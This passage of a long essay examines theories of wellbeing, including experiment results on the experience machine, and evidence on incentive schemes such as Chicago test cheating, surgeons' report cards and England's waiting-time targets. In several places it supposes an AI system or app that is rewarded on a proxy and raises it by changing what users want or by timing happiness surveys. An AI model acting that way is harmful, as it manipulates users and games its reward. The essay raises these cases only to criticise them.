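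The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. Groups of about 24 read different descriptions of their real lives outside it. In one, they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and in another they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias in both directions. Some students read Nozick's original case. Others read about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. This second group had to say which life would be best for him from then on. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked people online about their own lives, and told another group that all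 their friends and relatives had already plugged in to separate machines.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's life in the machine was more enjoyable than his real one, so people could choose it for him and still believe that reality has some value. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy in both lives.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine |
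|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Nozick's original case | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine; prison outside | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine; riches in Monaco outside | 50% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine; an unfamiliar life outside | 59% |
| Weijers, students | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 55% |
| Weijers, online | One's own life | 42% |
| Weijers, online | One's own life; friends and family already in machines | 68% |
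| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure either way | 10% |

De Brigard's results suggest that people care about pleasure and about something connected with their existing lives. If people simply preferred reality, most of his students should have chosen to leave for Monaco. A simple preference for the life they knew would not explain the difference of 37 percentage points between the results for the prison and Monaco. The results are imprecise because, with 24 people, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure between about 31 and 69 per cent.

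The share choosing the machine was about 40 points higher in the first Boris case than in Nozick's case, but status quo bias does not explain all of that rise. Weijers attributes about 16 of those points to removing other distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger and 12 to the stranger's divided past. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the influence of attachment to one's own life, so the bias could account for between 12 and 24 points.

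Some of what looks like status quo bias may also be attachment to particular people. Support for the machine rose by 26 points when friends and family had already gone, even though reality was no less real. Someone who stays in De Brigard's machine to avoid losing everyone she knows may be acting reasonably. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the original refusals to psychological factors and adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

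People also struggle to imagine the thought experiment as described. About a third of the students who rejected Nozick's machine gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as a fear that it would break down. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Löhr, where 46 per cent of those who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

For these reasons Weijers and Nicholls (2018) reject both step 3 and step 4. But in a case designed to remove the bias, about 45 per cent of the students still chose reality for Boris, even though the machine promised him a much more enjoyable life. They were willing to give up a lot of his pleasure for something else. Weijers concludes only that the improved case provides no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters.

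Rowland's result, which looks like stronger evidence against hedonism, has a weakness that critics call the freebie problem. A person who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for Boris if it gives him no less pleasure, because there is a 5 per cent chance that reality matters too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's reply, that only one of the 73 people who chose reality gave an explanation suggesting that answer, addresses this second criticism but not the freebie problem.

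Together, the experiments suggest that many people place some value on reality, but less than philosophers once supposed. This modestly supports premise 1 against someone who proposes pleasure as the reward. It is little help in assessing premise 3, which depends on how large the loss is.

### The hedonist's reply

Suppose a machine were rewarded for the total pleasure in everyone's whole lives, measured without error. A hedonist would say that no amount of optimisation could then cause a loss. People distrust pleasure because of hangovers, neglected children and friends who discover a lie, but all of these reduce pleasure later or for somebody else, so the machine would count them. Once these harms are gone, everyone has a life that feels as good as a life can feel, for as long as it lasts. A critic has to explain how these people are worse off if none of them will ever notice.

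The hedonist can also explain why we are reluctant to plug into the experience machine. People who keep checking how much they are enjoying a game enjoy it less, which is known as the paradox of hedonism. Those who believe that games, friends and books matter for their own sake probably get more pleasure from them. Hedonism therefore gives us a reason to hold beliefs that conflict with it, so we should expect to be reluctant to plug in whether or not hedonism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the hedonist's strongest line of defence, and the usual quick dismissal of hedonism as methodologically unsound.

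The reply weakens the evidence against hedonism but doesn't support hedonism itself. A similar explanation could undermine the belief that pleasure is good, since brain reward evolved to help animals survive and reproduce. Nozick also gives an example without a machine or tank, asking whether we would want our children to have happy lives that depended on lies they never discovered, with friends who mocked them in private and partners who were secretly unfaithful. Few parents would, and it seems unlikely that all of them are just worried about the children finding out.

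Even if only happiness mattered, its order over a lifetime might matter as well as its total. Nozick suggests that most of us would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, if both contained the same total happiness. Many machines have objectives that do not favor the improving life. For example, yearly rewards of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 in either order. If a system gives each later year 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the improving life scores 5.23 and the declining life scores 5.61, so the system would choose the declining life.

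In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis asked participants about a future close to the hedonist's ideal, in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that provided constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future that we should try to bring about. The rest may have imagined boredom that the description ruled out, or judged the future morally rather than by how well each life went. Even so, anyone who wants to create that future would have to persuade nearly everyone else.

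### Changing what people want

On a desire theory, giving someone what she wants makes her better off, and so does getting her to want what she already has. Suppose the learner wants to talk with her husband's parents, and this desire has a strength of 8, so it counts for −8 while it is unfulfilled. An app might lead her to care just as strongly about finishing in the top ten of her league instead. It can fulfil that desire every week, which counts for +8. If only her present desires count, her wellbeing has risen by 16 points, even though she still cannot talk with his parents.

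In a more extreme example from Parfit, someone injects you with an addictive drug that causes a very strong desire for another dose each morning. The dose brings no pleasure, but going without it would soon be very painful, and you will always have enough. If each satisfied craving counts for 10 and your unmet wish to be free of the drug counts for −1,000 a year, you are 2,650 points better off after a year. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. Some theories might avoid it by ignoring desires that people would rather not have, but he points out that a person in agony would also rather not have the desire for the agony to stop, and that desire surely counts.

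His solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. You would prefer not to become addicted to a drug, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured, so the drug makes your life worse however many cravings it satisfies. If reward went up with each satisfied craving, the total for the same life would be very high.

This solution works because the addict in Parfit's example regrets the addiction. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online forum post, describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but leaves her more satisfied for the rest of her life and glad that she took it. Parfit holds that when people would be glad of whichever life they chose, the better life is the one they would be more strongly glad of. Under that rule, a system could justify changing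 people in this way by making them glad enough of the change.

The post argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who prefers to stay loyal to what she cares about now. Giving earlier preferences priority would rule out this kind of takeover, but it would also count against changes most people welcome, such as a man who never wanted children coming to love his daughter.

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a related process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it shifts, without the person choosing or noticing, to fit what she can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and learned to prefer the city will usually still prefer it wherever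 she lives, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change. A similar test for the learner would be to take away the leaderboard and see whether she went back to wanting the conversation.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that adaptation makes satisfaction a poor measure of how people are doing. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen regarded widows as an especially deprived group, and took their answers as a sign that they had come to expect very little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a desert region of southern India who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme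 reached them, they had apparently not felt angry about their situation, because they knew of no other.

The women in Sen's and Nussbaum's examples adapted to poverty without anyone setting out to make them content. A system rewarded for people's satisfaction would have an incentive to search for ways to produce the same contentment, and it could try different methods on millions of people.

Desire theorists usually reply that only informed desires count, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young man who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he has no idea what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. His choice does not show that the monastery is best for him. By the same reasoning, if the widows would have wanted more after seeing how healthier people lived, their low expectations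 would not count.

People can have strange desires even when they are fully informed. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count blades of grass. Some desire theorists accept that this is the best life for her, and those who don't are close to adopting an objective list theory. A system powerful enough to change what people want might also produce desires that persist when people are fully informed, so the learner could know exactly how the app had changed her and still not mind.

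To condemn such a system, a desire theorist would have to say that a desire may not count toward wellbeing because of how it was formed. A reward signal would then have to reflect how people's desires were formed as well as whether they were satisfied.

Theorists of adaptive preference can also be too quick to discount what people say. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to treating disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation, because this assumes that their lives are worse without showing it. Sen had independent reasons to think the widows were in poor health. Anyone who claims that contented users of an app have adapted to a worse life needs similar evidence.

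### Whether one good can replace another

Even a signal that leaves out friendship might do no harm overall if something else could make up for it. On Bentham's hedonism, enough of any pleasure can replace any other. Suppose a human gets 10,000 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, and an oyster gets one unit a year. An oyster that lived for more than 800,000 years would then have the better life. Parfit compares 50 superb years of human life with an endless human life that contains only a few small pleasures each day, and denies that the endless life would be better. If he is right, even an endless stream of small satisfactions cannot always make up for losing the best things in a life.

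Needs are the other reason to doubt that goods can replace one another. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including health, affiliation and control over one's environment, and holds that more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. It is more plausible that each need has a minimum, below which other goods compensate poorly or not at all, than that no loss of friendship, however small, could ever be worth a gain in anything else. Some people are right to take well-paid jobs far from their friends, for example. The learner might reasonably give up one of her five weekly evenings with friends for better Spanish, but not all five. A narrow objective would then do most damage to people already close to a minimum.

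Tay and Diener's *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011) provides some evidence on how different needs relate to wellbeing, from surveys in 123 countries. Basic needs such as food and shelter were most closely associated with how people rated their lives, and social needs and respect with positive feelings. That is a reason not to rely on one need or one measure. But the association between any one need and wellbeing was largely independent of whether people had met their other needs. This fits an additive model of wellbeing better than a model in which lacking a single good ruins everything. The study measured only how people felt and how they rated their lives. Also, few surveys reach people in extreme isolation, for whom a minimum level of social contact would matter most.

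Other surveys suggest one good measure might capture most of what the rest do. *Different Types of Well-Being?* (Disabato, Goodman and colleagues, 2016) compared a measure of happiness and life satisfaction with one of meaning, personal growth, relationships and autonomy. In a sample of more than 7,000 people from over a hundred countries, the two correlated at .96 after allowing for measurement error. Someone who scores high on one will almost certainly score high on the other. This is a real difficulty for the claim that any single measure must leave out a great deal, and premise 1 could be true of a wellbeing questionnaire but make little practical difference.

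Part of the overlap may arise because the same people answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, and a cheerful person may give high marks to everything. Self-reports can also agree with one another and still miss poor health, as with Sen's widows. The overlap can disappear when researchers compare countries instead of individuals. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), Oishi and Diener used data from 132 countries and found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning.

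A more serious limitation is that these correlations come from people whose answers nobody was trying to raise. As with the chatbot that answered grammar questions, a questionnaire that works well for research could become a much worse measure once a machine is heavily optimised using the answers as its reward. For example, an app could raise its users' reported happiness by asking them just after they had won something, without affecting their friendships or health.

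### Four test cases

Parfit ends by suggesting that a plausible theory might combine hedonism with an objective list, so that the best life contains things such as knowledge and love, and the person enjoys them. On this view, a life with only pleasure or only the other goods lacks something, so a reward signal would have to track both.

The table compares each life with an ordinary one that the same person could have led. In contented dependence, a person lets a machine make most of her decisions and is happy with this. A doctor who works in a war zone might have a hard but chosen life. Compulsive use without enjoyment comes closest to being a loss on every theory of wellbeing, so evidence that people can want things without liking them matters whichever theory is correct.

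| Case | Hedonism | Sum of all desires | Informed preferences about one's whole life | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bliss in an experience machine | No loss | Loss if her unmet desires about the real world outweigh the desires the machine satisfies | Loss only if she would prefer reality | Loss of real friendship, knowledge and achievement |
| Compulsive use without enjoyment | Loss of the pleasure she could have had elsewhere | No loss if her urges are strong and she always satisfies them | Loss if she would prefer to be free of the urges | Loss if it takes the place of goods on the list |
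| Contented dependence | No loss if it lasts and she would be no happier otherwise | No loss if it satisfies her desires as well as an ordinary life would | No loss if she would still prefer it after learning the facts | Loss if the list includes autonomy or developing one's abilities |
| A hard but chosen life | Loss if it contains less pleasure overall; perhaps none on Preference-Hedonism | Depends on whether her ambitions outweigh her daily wishes for relief | No loss if she would still choose it after learning the facts | No loss if the hardship brings enough of the goods on the list |

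## Schools, hospitals and firms that reward a number

Health and learning matter on every major theory of wellbeing, either as goods in themselves or because they help people enjoy life and get what they want. In recent decades governments have attached incentives to schools' exam results and to hospitals' surgical death rates and waiting times. Some of these incentives did serious damage, others did lasting good, and one scheme in Texas appears to have helped some disadvantaged pupils and harmed others.

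### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published a catalogue of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. An updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), includes a large insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", because policyholders complained when the company paid them too little but usually kept quiet when it paid too much.

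The company's pay rises had a similar fault. Outstanding workers got 5 per cent, nearly everyone else got 4, and people guilty of gross negligence got 3. But anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. Excellent work therefore earned most workers one extra percentage point, while good attendance was worth four or five.

Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' preference for simple, quantifiable standards and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. Universities can count publications more easily than good teaching, so they reward professors almost entirely for research. He also gives two causes that have little to do with measurement. Sometimes the people in charge want the behavior they reward, whatever they claim, and sometimes they accept an inefficient scheme because they think it is fair.

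Kerr chose his examples to make a point, so they do not show how often incentives have bad effects. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent. In 1993, 570 of 598 such cases ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may have influenced the findings, but people probably start these proceedings mostly when somebody is plainly struggling, and Kerr gives no figures for counties that paid the same fee for either finding.

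Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewarding one goal while hoping for another can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two conflicting goals. A university might, for example, reward research and expect most professors to teach conscientiously anyway. This works only if people will do part of their job well for no extra reward. The best-known economic model of the problem also assumes this.

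### A teacher with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why firms so often pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. They answer that most jobs involve several tasks, and that rewarding one affects how much attention people give to the others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

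Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week with a class to divide between drill, which the test covers, and reasoning, which it does not. Facts are of little use to pupils who cannot reason with them, and reasoning is of little use without facts, so let the benefit to pupils be the hours of drill multiplied by the hours of reasoning. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus for test scores leads her to spend nine hours on drill and one on reasoning, scores rise but the benefit falls to 9, so the bonus harms her pupils on net.

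Supporters of such bonuses expect them to make teachers work harder. That may happen, but at a nine-to-one split this teacher would have to work nearly 17 hours to bring the benefit back to 25. Their argument is stronger if teachers were already neglecting drill. A teacher who spends one hour on drill and nine on reasoning also produces a benefit of 9, and a modest bonus that moved her to an even split would raise it to 25.

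The result also changes if drill improves reasoning. A pupil who knows the times tables by heart can concentrate on the harder parts of a problem. If each hour of drill does as much for reasoning as s hours spent on reasoning directly, then d hours of drill and r hours of reasoning give a benefit of d × (r + s × d).

| Reasoning built by an hour of drill (s) | Benefit at 5 and 5 hours | Benefit at 9 and 1 hours | Best number of hours of drill |
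|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 17.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 10 |

The bonus stops doing net harm once s passes about 0.29. At 0.3, the result still falls short of the 35.7 that the best split would give. The school could not tell from the test scores alone which row it was in, because the bonus raises them in every row.

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point and will do that much for a fixed wage. A teacher on a fixed wage does not mind how she divides those hours between drill and reasoning, so she follows the school's wishes. If the school adds even a small bonus for drill, she moves every hour to drill, because the two are equally tiring and only drill earns the bonus. If pupils who are taught no reasoning gain nothing, the school does best to pay no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom prove this for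 a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure, and note that critics of test-based pay had argued the same for teachers.

That extreme result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the teacher. In the more general case, the best bonus for drill is:

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more drill, and B₂ is the value of a little more reasoning. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs of effort and is the amount of reasoning she drops for each extra unit of drill. The numerator is the value of the extra drill minus the value of the reasoning it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when test scores are noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r, which no longer means reasoning here). Suppose drill is worth 1, reasoning is worth 2 and the scores have no noise. If each unit of drill displaces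 0.4 units of reasoning, the best bonus is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it displaces 0.6 units, the best bonus is −0.2, so the school should discourage drill. If drill makes reasoning easier to teach, the ratio is negative and the best bonus is above 1.

A school could also have different teachers teach drill and reasoning, so that a bonus for drill would not take time away from reasoning lessons. Firms appear to follow some of this logic already. According to Holmström and Milgrom, McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees bear the loss if they let the restaurant run down, but a manager with a large sales bonus would not, so the company keeps the manager's incentive weak.

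### Test scores that rose without the learning

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mostly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. That year, they began to attach serious consequences to the scores. If fewer than 15 per cent of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the school went on probation and its staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

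Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on their pupils' behalf. They had every pupil's answer to every test question in grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000. One sign of cheating was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. Another was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as 15 weak pupils all getting the same five hard questions right. Either sign could appear without cheating, but in honest classes the two were largely unrelated. Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed most moderate cheating in simulations.

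Cheating increased when more depended on the test results. Under the strictest definition, cheating was suspected in 1.1 per cent of the tests examined. In classes with low previous scores, the probation policy added about 0.4 percentage points to this figure and the new rule on moving up a year added about 0.65. Classes with high previous scores showed no significant change. The threat of schools losing their staff seems to have been enough to encourage cheating, since no elementary school on probation lost its staff during these years.

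In 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the main exam (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Before the retest, they had identified the classes where they suspected cheating. These classes had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average of 14.3, but lost 16.2 of those points on the retest. Another group of classes had gained 20.6 points without suspicious answers and scored slightly higher on the retest, so some teachers had evidently raised scores by teaching well.

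Scores can also become inflated without anyone breaking the rules. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) examined the same Chicago policy and found sharp gains on the high-stakes test, but none for younger pupils on a low-stakes state exam. Schools also placed more children in special education and gave less attention to science and social studies. In Kentucky, Koretz and Barron (1998) found that gains on the state's own maths test were roughly four times as large as those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test of a sample of pupils that carries no consequences for schools.

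Kentucky's pupils did improve a little, but most of their apparent progress did not carry over to another test of the same subject. Inflated scores harm children indirectly, through what the school gave up to produce them and because parents and officials believe that children who need help are doing well.

### Effects on pupils' later lives

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every US state to test pupils annually, rate its schools and intervene in those that did not improve enough. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2009) compared states that already had such a system with states that had to create one. They found that by 2007 the law had raised average grade 4 maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations. They also found some evidence of maths gains in grade 8, mainly among pupils who had been doing badly, but no evidence of improvement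 in reading. The scores came from the National Assessment, so teachers had little reason to inflate them. Their later paper, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), found maths gains particularly among younger children from disadvantaged backgrounds.

It is harder to establish whether higher scores lead to better lives. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked the school records of more than a million children to tax data. They rated teachers by value added, which measures how far pupils' scores exceed the scores predicted from their earlier results and backgrounds. Pupils who spent a year with a teacher one standard deviation better on this measure earned about 1.3 per cent more at age 28. They were also more likely to go to college and less likely to have a child as a teenager.

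In 2017, Jesse Rothstein reproduced the main findings with data from North Carolina but disputed what they mean. Chetty and colleagues had relied on teachers moving between schools and grades, assuming that the pupils stayed much the same. Rothstein found that pupils' preparation changed when teachers moved. After adjusting for this, he found moderate bias in the ratings and concluded that the long-run results were too sensitive to the choice of controls to support strong conclusions. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that his check could fail even without bias, because the ratings and the measure of preparation use some of the same earlier scores.

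Chetty and colleagues may be right that teachers' value added predicts students' later earnings, but little depended on the measure for most of the teachers they studied. They acknowledge that it could predict earnings less well once teachers' jobs depend on it.

Studies of the incentives themselves avoid this problem. In *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, Mansfield and Slichter (2026) estimate that a typical US system with high-stakes tests in seven grades increased pupils' eventual time in education by 0.1 years. Effects on income were positive but mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They found no sign that pupils ended up in jobs that made less use of untested skills, as might have happened if teachers had drilled pupils at the expense of other abilities.

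*School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, by Eren, Figlio and colleagues, examines schools near the bottom of the ratings in one Southern state. Pupils at schools that received a lower rating went on to commit less crime and rely less on welfare programmes as adults, at least until their early thirties. These outcomes are better evidence about wellbeing than test scores, but the study covers only the schools under the most pressure.

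The Texas findings show why that restriction matters. From 1993 the state rated its high schools by the share of tenth-graders who passed its exit exams. David Deming and colleagues followed the pupils into adulthood, and Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* presents their results as the first evidence of the long-term effects of such pressure on pupils. According to Education Next's *Test-based accountability has beneficial long-term effects on the graduation rates* (2015), disadvantaged pupils at schools in danger of a failing grade became more likely to graduate and earned more, while those at schools seeking recognition for high performance got less education and earned less.

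One likely reason is that schools close to failing had many weak pupils and could raise their pass rates only by teaching them. Schools close to an award had fewer weak pupils and could keep some of their scores out of the calculation by placing them in special education, which Deming and colleagues found these schools did more often.

### Surgeons' report cards

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published hospital and surgeon figures in November of that year. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Early studies reported dramatic improvements in New York.

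Surgeons could lower their death rates by operating better or by operating on healthier people. Adjusting the figures for patients' health does not remove the incentive to choose healthier patients, because a surgeon can see that a patient's diabetes is unusually severe, while the state's records show only that the patient has diabetes. Even if the adjustment were right on average, a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, so avoiding risky patients might seem prudent. In one survey, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

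The early studies counted only people who received the operation, so they could not detect harm to those whom surgeons turned away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) covered elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so the report cards should have had little effect on who was in this group. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania from 1987 to 1994 with trends in other states.

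The group of patients receiving bypass surgery became healthier, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. Bypass operations increased only among heart attack patients who had not been in hospital during that year. The sicker patients, who had been in hospital, received fewer angioplasties, an alternative treatment. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 per cent. The effect on their death rate is less certain, because the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

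The report cards also had benefits. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a sign of better matching, and healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions. They still conclude that the policy left patients worse off, at least in the short run. They also found harm to sicker patients when they compared the two states only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland. But any other change specific to New York and Pennsylvania could have affected the results, and four years may be too short for hospitals to improve.

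Jonathan Kolstad's *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) estimated that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. If so, hospitals could keep much of the benefit, and remove a reason to turn patients away, by giving surgeons their results privately. However, a Healthcare Economist blog post, *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), draws on the study by Dranove and colleagues and a later one by Chen and Meinecke to conclude that report cards improve quality only when they are public, which is also when surgeons select patients.

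### Waiting times in England

English hospitals provide the best evidence that a blunt target can work. In 2000 the government set maximum waiting times for planned treatment, published each hospital's record and threatened to dismiss managers who failed. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such regime. They found that the share of patients facing long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. In a second study, in 2010, the team looked for the side effects that the multitask model predicts, and found no sign that hospitals had neglected work outside the target or that patients left hospital in worse health.

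A four-hour target for emergency departments produced a similar result. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found that doctors hurried to deal with patients just before the deadline and admitted more of them to hospital, at extra cost. But the affected patients waited about 20 minutes less, and their death rate fell by about 14 per cent.

These averages are compatible with serious harm to a few people. Bevan and Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), describe ambulances waiting outside emergency departments with patients on board, because the four-hour limit began only when the patient entered the department. They also report that one eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

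### When incentives replace other reasons

Incentives might also weaken a teacher's willingness to teach reasoning for no bonus, which in the multitask model stays the same whatever the school pays for drill. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine.

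A common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may have feared something worse would happen if they were often late, and then learned from the fine how mild the penalty was. Under this second explanation, the parents' motives did not change.

Attempts to repeat the finding have given mixed results. Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that Norwegian patients who were ready to leave hospital stayed longer where care providers were charged for the delay. Metcalf and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), tested versions of the day-care case in an online survey and did not reproduce the original pattern. People who imagine a fine may behave differently from parents who face one, so the survey weakens the finding but does not refute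 it.

The size of the incentive also matters. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students paid a tiny amount for each correct answer on a test did worse than unpaid students, while those paid at least ten times as much did better. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) found that gifts increased turnout at American Red Cross blood drives, despite a long-standing fear that payment would drive out donors' generosity, though some of the extra donors had switched from nearby drives. Such crowding out seems real but far from universal. It is most plausible where the incentive is small and people previously acted out of consideration for someone else.

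### Value capture

The insurance clerk who pays a doubtful claim still has the same values, and would probably stop if the company measured overpayments. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people whose values do change. They start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that supplies a simplified version of them, usually a number, and adopt the number in place of the values. For example, a person buys a step counter for her health and ends up caring about steps, or a researcher enters a field out of curiosity and a few years later wants citations.

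Nguyen's objection applies even to well-designed numbers. Institutions need figures that distant people with no local knowledge can understand, so the figures omit anything that requires such knowledge. Someone who makes such a figure her own goal has stopped adjusting her values to her own life. One of his examples is the ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder had studied through interviews. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, but many came to assume they wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them.

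Value capture can make a loss harder to notice, and so harder to correct in time, because the person now judges her life by the institution's measure. A professor who resents the publication count may campaign against it, but one who has adopted it as her own goal will be pleased with her progress.

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases, but thinks it is not entirely clear what. All simplified metrics distort our values by definition, but they also let us make decisions when the values themselves are too complicated to measure. A runner who aims to finish a marathon in under four hours is using a crude number, but she may enjoy running more because of it, and she can drop it when it stops helping her. Nguyen's argument is philosophical and draws on particular cases, so it does not show how many people lose that ability.

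### The case for shared numbers

Critics of metrics sometimes compare them with an idealised form of personal judgement. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials usually adopt numerical rules because outsiders do not trust their judgement, sometimes with good reason. One large Florida school district used to rely on teachers and parents to suggest children for its gifted programme. Card and Giuliano (2016) found that when the district began testing every child, the share of Black pupils in the programme rose by about 80 per cent and the share of Hispanic pupils by about 130 per cent. Many of these children had already met the district's standard, but nobody had suggested them.

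Measuring results can also reveal failures that colleagues overlook or hide. A public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary reported in 2001 that between 30 and 35 more babies had died there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Staff had raised concerns for years, but no one was responsible for comparing the unit's results with those of others. The harm from surgeons' report cards has to be weighed against cases like this one.

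Neither example required strong incentives. The Florida district used a test to find children, and comparing Bristol's results would have been enough to expose the problem there. People can support shared measurement and still oppose tying pay or jobs to the result.

### When a rewarded number helps

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) simulates people competing on a proxy. Much depends on what the proxy is worth when everyone pursues only that, which the model represents by the angle between the proxy and the goal. Each unit of effort then contributes the cosine of that angle to the goal, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees, zero at 90 and −0.5 at 120. Below 90 degrees, even people who care only about the proxy do some good. How far people drift from the goal also depends on how strongly they want to do the job well for its own sake. The equations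 are assumptions, but they separate whether people are gaming a measure from whether the gaming does net harm, two questions that critics of targets often confuse.

The English waiting-time targets had a small angle in this sense. Patients dislike waiting and can get sicker while they wait, so a hospital that pursued only the target would still have helped most of them. A surgeon, however, could have lowered his death rate by refusing everyone who was seriously ill.

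Two other differences help to explain why some schemes worked better than others. The first is whether people can raise the score more easily by other means than by doing the job. Surgeons could choose their patients, and Chicago's teachers could alter answer sheets. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in Chicago classes that contained more than one grade, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests. The second is whether the measured task had been neglected. This could explain why pressure on the worst schools in Texas helped pupils while pressure on better schools did not, although the better schools also had more opportunity to exclude weak pupils.

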